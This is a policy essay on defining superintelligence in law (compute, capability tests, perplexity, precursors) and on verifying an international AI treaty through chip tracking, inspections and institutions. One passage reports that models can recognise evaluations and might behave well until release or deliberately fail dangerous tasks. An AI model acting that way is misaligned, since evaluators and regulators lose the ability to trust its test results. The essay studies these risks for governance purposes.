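The definition does not require general intelligence. ControlAI's draft counts as AI any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. A computer worm that learned to move through military networks might therefore qualify as a superintelligence, even if it could do nothing else. Sobel, who introduced the bill, described something different, an entity capable of "improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", according to Pinsent Masons. Evaluators can at least look for those traits, but the definition mentions none of them.

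According to Common Dreams, the American bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar counts a system as superintelligent if it could disempower humanity or if it exceeds human abilities "across most domains". The second criterion depends on how one counts domains. A model that beats people at 20 branches of mathematics but loses to them at 10 kinds of practical work exceeds them in two-thirds of domains, or in one of 11 if mathematics is a single domain. An earlier summary from Sanders and Casar also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the required level, which is sensible because a developer can change a model's abilities substantially after its main training.

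### Training compute

Compute is the easiest of the four to apply, because a developer knows it before training starts and the model cannot influence the result. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C* / *r*ᵗ in *t* years. One that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years if the compute needed fell threefold each year, and about 2.8 × 10²² if it fell sixfold. One that takes 10²⁶ operations today, which is the American states' threshold, would take a tenth of that after about 2.1 years at the slower rate and about 1.3 years at the faster one.

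Estimates of the real rate vary widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research institute Epoch AI, studied language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the fall was about fourfold a year. Ho and others later measured capability by benchmark scores instead of text prediction and got higher estimates.

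A sixfold fall lies outside the 2024 study's interval, but the study's data end in 2023. METR found this autumn that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, although the company's training compute was not growing any faster. Better methods are the obvious explanation, so the older estimates may now be too low, at least for the leading companies. They may be too high for everyone else, since Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reported in 2025 that much of the historical gain came from changes that help large models far more than small ones.

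Two models from 2024 show that training compute can be a poor guide to capability. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. In December the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which scored higher on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. By the usual rule of thumb, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth as many. Meta's model was well above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and DeepSeek's was well below it. Five months of progress explains only part of the gap, because DeepSeek also chose a design that uses a small fraction of the model's weights for each token.

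A legislature could lower its threshold each year to keep up with better algorithms. The European Commission can amend its threshold for this reason, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows only increases. Lowering a threshold cannot work indefinitely, though. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, then after ten years a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²¹, which a single Nvidia H100 chip could perform in about seven weeks. The trend may well stop before then, but a compute limit seems more like a measure that works for some years than a permanent definition.

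A compute limit also does not account for changes that make a finished model more useful without much further training, such as better tools. But it restricts a developer that wastes computation on a poor design or trains a very large model for a harmless specialised purpose, such as weather forecasting.

### Tested capability

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers want to know. An evaluator gives a model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and scores the attempt. Developers can test partly trained versions, but they can't get the full results until they have built the model, and by then somebody could already steal or misuse it.

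A failed test does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because the same model may succeed a month later with better instructions, better tools or more time. Evaluators also look only for dangers they have thought of. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more transformative abilities soon, but admits in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company may not be testing for them now. He adds that the benchmarks of the GPT-3 era were of little use by the time of GPT-4, because models had nearly reached the maximum score. A law that named particular tests would need frequent revision.

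Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who runs 100 tests has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If customers then gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it would happen about 1,000 times a day.

Tests can also overstate danger. The test questions may have been in a model's training data, or the model may complete short, well-defined tasks in a practice network but fail against a real company's defenders. A regulator that relied on the score would block a model that posed little threat.

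Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models distinguished test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though less well than people did. Models have become far more capable since then, and OpenAI expects this awareness to increase further. A model that recognises a test might behave well until its release, or deliberately fail at a dangerous task. This undermines tests of conduct more than tests of ability, because a model can pass a conduct test just by being careful, but to fool an ability test it must hide a skill that evaluators are trying hard to draw out. Evaluators can make tests resemble ordinary use, briefly train the model on the skill to see whether hidden ability appears, or examine its internal workings, but none of these methods is yet guaranteed to work.

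### Perplexity

Pachocki wants developers to track perplexity and agree on limits based partly on it. The score comes from giving a model text it has not seen and recording the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

Perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive correct tokens. The product of these probabilities is 1/16, and (1/16)^(−1/2) is 4, so the model's uncertainty was on average equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this score, which is about 1.39 in this example using natural logarithms, as researchers normally do.

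| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but "transformative" |

Perplexity's main attraction is that it reflects better methods as well as more compute. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, the new model may fall below a compute threshold, but its perplexity will match the old one's. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of such discoveries as soon as 2027. Developers can also monitor the score during training, and sometimes predict it beforehand. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final score from models trained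 with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A company could therefore know in advance that a planned run would probably cross an agreed limit.

#### Can different companies compare their scores?

They can do so only if they use the same text and the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, as Mint's *Explained* notes. In the example above, the model gave the whole passage a probability of 1/16. If another company's model also gave the passage a probability of 1/16, but its tokeniser treated the passage as one token, that model would have a perplexity of 16 instead of 4, although it predicted the text equally well.

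Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests reporting bits per byte, which corrects for differences in how models split text by dividing the total bits by the original text's length in bytes. If two models split an 8-byte passage differently but each assign it a probability of 1/16, which corresponds to 4 bits, both score 0.5 bits per byte.

The choice of text is harder to fix. OpenAI's figures measure how well its models predict OpenAI's own internal code. Another company's model could score badly only because that company's programmers write differently, or could score better after training on similar code without becoming more capable in general. Developers would need a common set of text that covers many subjects and that none of them had trained on. So far only Microsoft has published a comparable figure. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft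 uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use the same code. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity measures the pretrained model, so it misses most of what developers do to the model afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Giving it a web browser or other tools has the same effect. thezvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have missed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time, including its first reasoning models.

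Even for pretraining, nobody knows how to translate a perplexity score into a list of abilities. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He thinks lower perplexity drives the abilities, but thezvi replies that almost everything about AI improves over time, so two measures can move together without one causing the other. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it used little data. Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

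Prediction error also has a minimum above zero, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows what that minimum is. If it is 0.60 for OpenAI's code, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 removed 0.08 of the 0.39 that could still be removed, or about 21%. A step from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 0.06 of the remaining 0.16, or about 38%. The second step looks smaller on the graph but might bring a much larger gain in ability, so setting a limit slightly too loose could be a serious mistake.

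Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. thezvi wants Anthropic and Google to publish their perplexity scores even if outsiders cannot yet compare them. He notes that Anthropic prefers capability tests, and that securities law may prevent the company from publishing new figures until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share listing ends.

### Acting earlier, through precursors

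If the only certain test of a superintelligence is the harm it does, a law has to restrict something that comes before superintelligence. The British draft does this through precursors, with a separate legal test for each kind. A resource must be something officials can count, such as computing capacity. Improvement in a skill must reasonably suggest that a system is getting closer to superintelligence. An accelerant is a research goal that, if achieved, would make superintelligence significantly more likely.

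The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses this idea, restricting the ingredients of nerve agents as well as the agents themselves. Many of those ingredients have ordinary uses, so the convention permits them for peaceful purposes, in types and quantities that fit those purposes. The British draft is stricter on this point. ControlAI wrote it so that a developer who deliberately improved a listed skill could not defend the work as incidental to other research.

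The exact wording of each precursor therefore matters. One of the listed skills is obtaining enough money, without meaningful human direction, to pay for infrastructure or services. A hedge fund's improved automated trading program might fit that description, though it would clearly not be a step towards superintelligence. The ban on automated research also has no minimum size. Researchers have long used software to search for better designs of small neural networks. An automated search for a better spam filter could be an offence if nobody approved each important stage.

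The draft includes some protection against this. Before prescribing precautions, the Home Secretary would have to show Parliament how each one reduces a specific danger and why it restricts no more than that danger requires. An improvement counts only if a qualified expert would consider it meaningful. Test scores can be evidence but are not conclusive, so a company can argue that its model had merely learned the test. This flexibility also makes it hard for a company to know in advance whether it is breaking the law.

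A minimum compute threshold would exempt small systems such as spam filters from the ban on automated research. A threshold of 10²³ training operations, for example, would also exempt most university projects. Parliament would have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient, and research on a small model might still reveal a method that works on large ones. But without a threshold, the draft would criminalize people who pose no danger, which would make it harder to win scientists' support for a ban.

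### Which tests people want to combine

Most proposals use an easy, early measure to select models for closer assessment, then use that assessment to decide what happens to them. Amodei's June plan works this way, with compute deciding which models undergo testing. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds that include its benchmark results and number of users. Without that power, a capable model trained with little compute would never be assessed closely.

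The proposed bans combine several kinds of test. The British draft defines superintelligence by outcome, and uses expert judgement and test scores to assess the precursor skills. The American bill uses ability, outcome and compute.

OpenAI would combine a limit based on perplexity and other evaluations with a test of monitorability. Pachocki's example of a milestone for passing the limit is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that he did not specify how to measure that milestone or who would verify it. The combination is promising because each part covers a gap in the other. A perplexity limit does not measure whether people can monitor a model, and a monitoring test on today's models is weak evidence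 about a much more capable one. The combination still needs capability tests to detect progress made after pretraining.

How strict to make any of these limits depends on whether it is worse to restrict a safe system or to miss a dangerous one. If Miotti is right that one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a law should accept many false alarms to avoid a single miss. False alarms are the bigger problem if Sacks is right that the main danger is a market closed to small companies. More accurate tests would reduce both kinds of error, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much of each to accept.

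## How compliance with an agreement could be checked

A government that stopped its companies from training more powerful models would want proof that other governments had done the same. As *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out, whether countries can reach an agreement may depend on whether each can tell if the others are keeping it. No government has yet had to verify a treaty that limits AI, but researchers have worked out in some detail how one could, and most of their plans depend on tracking chips.

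### Why chips are the usual point of control

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and chips. Data and algorithms are hard to monitor because they take up almost no space, and electricity is hard to monitor because it has many other uses. AI chips are specialised and expensive, and a frontier model needs thousands of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, therefore proposes accounting for the use of chips instead of power or algorithms.

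Very few companies can make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the most advanced processors, only ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that print them, and three companies make the fast memory they use. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that inspectors could therefore follow every new chip from the factory to a data centre. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years. China's own chip industry is growing, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

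Large numbers of chips are hard to hide. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night and needs bulky cooling equipment.

### What a limit of sixteen chips would achieve

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller ones would not. The treaty would also cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ operations.

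To make these limits enforceable, the draft would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100s in one cluster outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would notice the rule. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak. Sixteen of them do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second, so:

10²² / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 18 days

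10²⁴ / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume that training uses a less precise number format, which doubles the chip's peak speed, and achieves a slightly larger share of that peak. Under either set of assumptions, someone with a legal, unregistered cluster could train a small model but would need years to train a prohibited one. Larger clusters are much faster. The table's last column shows when Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered clusters of each size.

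| Chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Expected registration after the treaty starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 2.9 days | 289 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 |

The timetable is hard to reconcile with the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to register everything above the limit. The later date could also let a prohibited training run finish undetected, because a cluster of just under 100 chips could complete one in about ten months, while the authorities might take two years to find it.

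Better algorithms would shorten all these times. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate from past trends, then a training run that would take sixteen chips five years with today's algorithms would take them 20 months after one year of progress, less than seven months after two, and about ten weeks after three. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train.

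Distributed training would also make compliance harder to check. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, so developers usually put them in one building with very fast connections. If better methods let distant groups of chips train a model over slower links, many small sites could do the work of a large one. A hundred groups of 16 chips would need 18 days for 10²⁴ operations if they lost no time to communication, and six months if they ran at a tenth of that speed. The draft counts groups that work together as a single cluster, wherever they are, so such a run would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to detect it. The draft would also ban research into distributed methods that let developers avoid monitored sites.

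The limit alone also doesn't address chips that are already missing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owner. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, but about a million would remain unaccounted for. If 1% of those were in one place, they could perform more than 10²⁴ operations in three days.

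A higher limit would be much easier to enforce. Andrea Miotti and his co-authors proposed in 2025 to prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ operations and require a licence for those above 10²⁵. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. But their limit would let a licensed developer use a thousand times as much compute as MIRI's would. Even perfect verification would not help if a dangerous model could be trained with less compute than the limit allows.

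### Finding the chips

Inspectors have to find the chips and then work out what they are computing. The table, based mostly on these three papers, compares the main methods for each task.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers and tracking | New chips that never reach a declared site | Chips sold before tracking began, if sales records are poor | Sales records exist; tracking needs new rules | Who owns chips, and where |
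| Satellite images and power data | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | Smaller or concealed sites; what the chips compute | Available now | Few |
| On-site inspection | The chips at a known or suspected site | Sites nobody suspects | Available now, given access | Equipment and, at some sites, military work |
| Network taps and sensors | Large undeclared uses of known chips | Uses within the margin of error | Unsolved research problems | Models, code and data, unless protected |
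| Features built into chips | What each chip has run | Older chips, and any with flawed security | Years away for versions that resist governments | Models, code and data, unless protected |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially any violation | Small teams of loyal staff | Available now | Whatever the person knows |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Hard to judge from public information | In use now | The agencies' own sources |

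Registers are the simplest of these methods. Under MIRI's draft, each country would declare where its clusters are and what chips they contain, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Companies could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, though chips from small clusters might have to move to a larger monitored site.

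Inspectors could then compare the register with manufacturers' sales records. If the records show that a country bought 5 million chips but it has declared only 4.8 million, inspectors would know that 200,000 are missing, though they may not be able to tell where the chips went. Smuggling makes chips harder to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had probably entered China illegally by 2025. The information in a register is less sensitive than it might seem. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

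Inspectors can search satellite images for sites missing from the register without needing anyone's permission. In a study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Large sites have distinctive cooling towers, while smaller ones use the same kind of cooling as hotels and hospitals. Electricity records help at a similar scale if the utility cooperates, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could also belong to a factory or a cryptocurrency mine, so someone would still have to visit the site.

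A newer method checks a chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as novel but not invasive. It can show that a chip has stayed in the right region, but if a chip stops replying, inspectors learn only that something is wrong. The chip also has to prove its identity, so the method depends on the chip's security.

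### Inspecting a data centre

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that physical inspections could start immediately if inspectors had access to the sites. Inside a building, rows of servers and their cooling are unmistakable, and inspectors can count chips and compare serial numbers with the register. Nuclear inspectors have long done similar work. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals between visits.

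Inspections of undeclared sites are harder to arrange. MIRI's draft provides for challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. It allows at most 20 of these a year in any one country. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, so inspectors would need good intelligence about where to go.

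The draft requires the United States and China to agree on each challenge inspection, so either could refuse an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, though, and other governments could treat it as evidence of a violation. The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no country asked for one in the convention's first 25 years.

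### Checking what the chips are computing

A site full of declared chips may be serving customers or training a prohibited model. Running a finished model (inference) requires much less communication between chips than training does. Inspectors could therefore install slow network cables that allow inference but make large-scale training impractical. Scher and colleagues say this works for 2025 algorithms, but it might not work for later ones.

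Under the draft agreement, a developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical staff before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to confirm that the run used only methods on an approved list and approve it in writing. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data, but a company would still have good reason to worry that they would remember what they had seen.

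Baker and colleagues propose a way for inspectors to check a company's work without seeing its secrets. The company declares what it ran and supplies the model, code and data in protected form. Devices attached to the servers record samples of the data that the chips exchange, or measure the chips' power use. A small, separate cluster then reruns random parts of the declared work and compares the results. The inspectors' side supplies and guards this cluster's chips, and the company's side controls what leaves the room. The inspectors might learn only whether the company had passed.

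*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a related method that would record traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world. It would not require a device on every chip, or require either side to trust a processor supplied by the other. Inspectors would still need to compare the recordings with what the company had declared, and the method cannot find undeclared data centres.

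Power measurements let inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did, but the margin of error could hide a prohibited run. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of that, the remaining 1% would exceed the limit in MIRI's draft. Baker and colleagues designed their system to detect violations that use thousands of chips for several months, and even 2,000 chips running for two months do about four times as many operations as the draft allows. So their methods might catch a frontier training run but miss one just over MIRI's limit.

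These methods are not ready, because researchers still need to build suitable sensors, learn to predict how much power a given job should use, and find reliable ways to spot false declarations. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial progress, a determined government could defeat both the attached devices and the features built into chips. In the meantime, MIRI's draft would station inspectors at the data centres and require operators to switch off any chips the inspectors could not verify. This would work with today's technology, but operators could not use the switched-off chips to serve customers.

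### Features built into chips

A chip can also help verify what it runs. Secure boot allows the chip to start only with approved software, which can record what the chip runs. Confidential Computing lets the chip run an agreed program on encrypted data, so an inspector can test a company's model without being able to copy it. The chip then signs the result to prove which program produced it. Several manufacturers already offer versions of these features. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried some in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology nonprofit.

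In principle this is the most informative method, because it shows what the chip did directly, with no need to infer it from outside. But it requires each government to trust hardware that the other may have designed, made or held for years. The existing features also have a poor security record. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024, according to Intel figures cited by Baker and colleagues. Manufacturers often cannot fix a hardware flaw once the chip is made. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and Epoch counts five times as many frontier AI chips.

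Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that ideal versions would take two to five years to develop, while less secure ones could be ready within months. They had seen no significant progress by late 2025, so they still expected the ideal versions to take two to five more years. Updating existing chips would then take another one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were, while replacing them might take four years.

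Some designs would enforce the rules as well as check compliance, either by making chips block prohibited work or by letting the treaty's members disable them remotely. Remote disabling would give whoever controlled it great power over another country's economy, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring approval from several parties.

### People who know

Large projects need many people, and any of them might report a violation. MIRI's draft would protect employees, contractors, officials and their families from retaliation, cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting violations, and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues think nuclear inspections suffer because the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't protect informants from retaliation by their own governments.

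If each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of 200 people reports it that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With ten people, it is less than 10%. Governments choose loyal people for secret work and punish those who talk, so the real chance may be much lower. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but don't know how well they would work.

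Interviews could help check compliance with the ban on research, because research leaves fewer physical traces than training does. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials could interview many of them, monitor where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. This would seriously intrude on the lives of people who had done nothing wrong, and some of those interviewed would surely lie.

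Intelligence agencies would look for violations whatever the treaty said. The draft would have each country use its own satellites, intercepted communications and other technical means, and promise not to interfere with anyone else's. The Soviet Union and the United States made the same promise in their 1972 treaty on missile defences. An agency that finds evidence of a violation may have to reveal how it got it to persuade other countries, and could then lose the source. If its government keeps the evidence secret, a rival is unlikely to trust the accusation.

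### Could a secret project stay hidden?

The most serious doubt is whether anyone could find a data centre that a government was determined to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first at detecting such sites. They think investigators could find most unconcealed sites with 10,000 chips, but they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000-chip figure rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

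The low limit in MIRI's draft would leave some margin for error if a site escaped notice. Secretly training a model with 10²⁴ operations would break the treaty, but Scher and colleagues do not expect such a model to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about ten months to reach 10²⁶ operations, which would give whistleblowers and spies more time to expose it. If inspectors also tracked every new chip, the site could not easily expand or replace chips that wore out.

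Several methods together should also work better than one. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of finding a site, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87.5%. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of checks as largely independent, but a government that controls the site, its records and its staff could weaken several of them at once. The actual chance of detection would therefore probably be lower, though perhaps still high enough to deter a government with much to lose from exposure.

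Detection also has to be quick. Under the draft's dispute procedure, an accused country would have five days to explain itself, while 10,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in three days. Other members could request an immediate inspection, but by the time inspectors arrived, the model might already be finished and small enough to fit on a few drives. The procedure is fast enough to interrupt a long run but too slow to stop one that only just exceeds the limit.

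Countries outside the agreement would not have to declare anything. But the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could still deter and detect projects in those countries.

### Would watching training still be enough?

MIRI's draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that verification would become harder if that changed. METR's finding this autumn that AI had helped roughly double Anthropic's rate of improvement suggests that it is changing. A data centre that never trains a large model might still be running models that do research for one. In July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) repeated their claim that the draft would be "technically sufficient"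 if countries implemented it immediately, but again warned that progress could make it less effective.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes software that would scan users' requests and models' answers on monitored chips for signs of prohibited research. AI companies already use similar scans to detect attempts to make biological weapons. But research on better algorithms looks much like ordinary programming, so the software would probably raise many false alarms. It would also have to examine the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people. It could not detect research at a small secret site, but inspectors could still prevent anyone from using the results at the largest known sites.

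### How long could verification last?

The two main plans differ on how long the checks could work. Baker and colleagues think a given level of capability probably cannot be prevented forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification as a way to understand the newest models and build defences before others can copy those models. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be too hard to defend against. They want an agreement that could last for decades if necessary, with the research ban keeping its limits from becoming obsolete.

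If the research ban failed, better algorithms could eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a cluster small enough to be legal and unregistered. An agreement could depend mainly on counting chips for a few years, but over decades it would depend mainly on the research ban, the part inspectors would find hardest to check.

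## What institutions an agreement would need

Finding a hidden data centre achieves little unless somebody has the authority to shut it down. An agreement to restrict AI therefore has to assign each of these jobs:

- setting limits, and changing them as chips and algorithms improve
- inspecting sites
- deciding whether a member has broken the rules
- responding to violations
- sharing the benefits of permitted AI, so that countries have a reason to join
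- relaxing the restrictions when they are no longer necessary, and dealing with members that leave before then

MIRI's draft gives most of these jobs to the United States and China. Other designs would give them to a world agency, a joint laboratory or a small group of allies. Another strategy needs no treaty and relies on each power's ability to sabotage the other's projects.

### Who votes, who pays and who has a veto

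The draft by Scher and colleagues creates an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. The council sets policy and the budget, approves short-notice inspections and appoints the head of a technical body, which tracks chips and proposes changes to the rules. Both members must agree to every decision, and either can veto what the technical body does. Other countries in the agreement may suggest amendments, and the council can invite them to its discussions, but they have no vote. The council members pay the whole regular budget.

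Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects which countries lead in AI, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They leave room for more members, depending on what countries negotiate. A country without a seat would be accepting limits that two foreign governments could change without its consent.

An earlier draft treaty, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would spread power more widely. Its Article III would create an International Superintelligence Agency, with a yearly conference where every country has one vote on policy and the budget. Inspections would be approved by a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten countries elected by region for two-year terms. Most decisions would need only a majority, and no country would have a veto. All the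 agency's members would fund it, on a scale derived from the United Nations' own.

This agency closely resembles the IAEA, whose 35-member board also decides most questions by majority. OpenAI suggested something like the IAEA in 2023, and The Elders, a group of former politicians, called for a treaty to set up an AI safety agency, according to LawAI.

Disagreement over a veto helped defeat the first attempt to control nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with mining. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan, insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its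 veto. The Baruch Plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

MIRI's draft avoids both disputes by giving each power a veto and applying the same limits to both from the start. Agreement is also easier in one way, because neither power has a superintelligence to give up. But the American government owned the bombs it offered to destroy, whereas private companies own most of the AI that a treaty would restrict and would lobby against the treaty.

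### Keeping the limits up to date

The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, so a fixed limit would get weaker every year. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either country could restore the old limit by withholding its consent. The earlier draft has the same 30-day rule, but a majority of its council could keep the new limit in place.

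The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Expert panels review the science at least every four years. A two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing countries can then speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical, and the decision binds even the countries that voted against it. The members have tightened the rules this way several times. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

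Tightening the limits was relatively cheap because manufacturers could sell substitutes for most of the banned chemicals. Companies have no obvious substitute for a more capable general-purpose model, so each time an AI limit was lowered, it would probably meet more resistance than the last.

### Inspectors, and what they cannot do

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff until the early 1990s. Governments spent years negotiating over inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the proposed text. Biological weapons work is hard to inspect because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons. AI would be easier to inspect for as long as frontier training needs large clusters of specialised chips.

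The IAEA has inspectors, but it can't make a government obey them. In 1993 it demanded a special inspection in North Korea, after intelligence from member states pointed to undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision but left in 2003. In 2006, 13 years after the inspectors had detected the problem, North Korea tested a bomb. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until that year.

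Hunt offers the Chemical Weapons Convention as a more hopeful example, since 98% of the world's countries have ratified it. Members have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified that most were destroyed. But Syria used sarin again in 2017, four years after joining, and the other members suspended its voting rights in 2021.

Chemical weapons were also easier to give up than superintelligence might be. By the 1990s, most armed forces thought they could win wars without them. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the next war has a much stronger reason to cheat on an agreement.

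*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes relying on a network of national AI safety institutes with the power to pause development. Several countries already have such institutes, so the network could start sooner than a new agency. But each institute answers to its own government, and China would be unlikely to accept an American institute's assurance that an American model was safe.

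### Sanctions, sabotage and force

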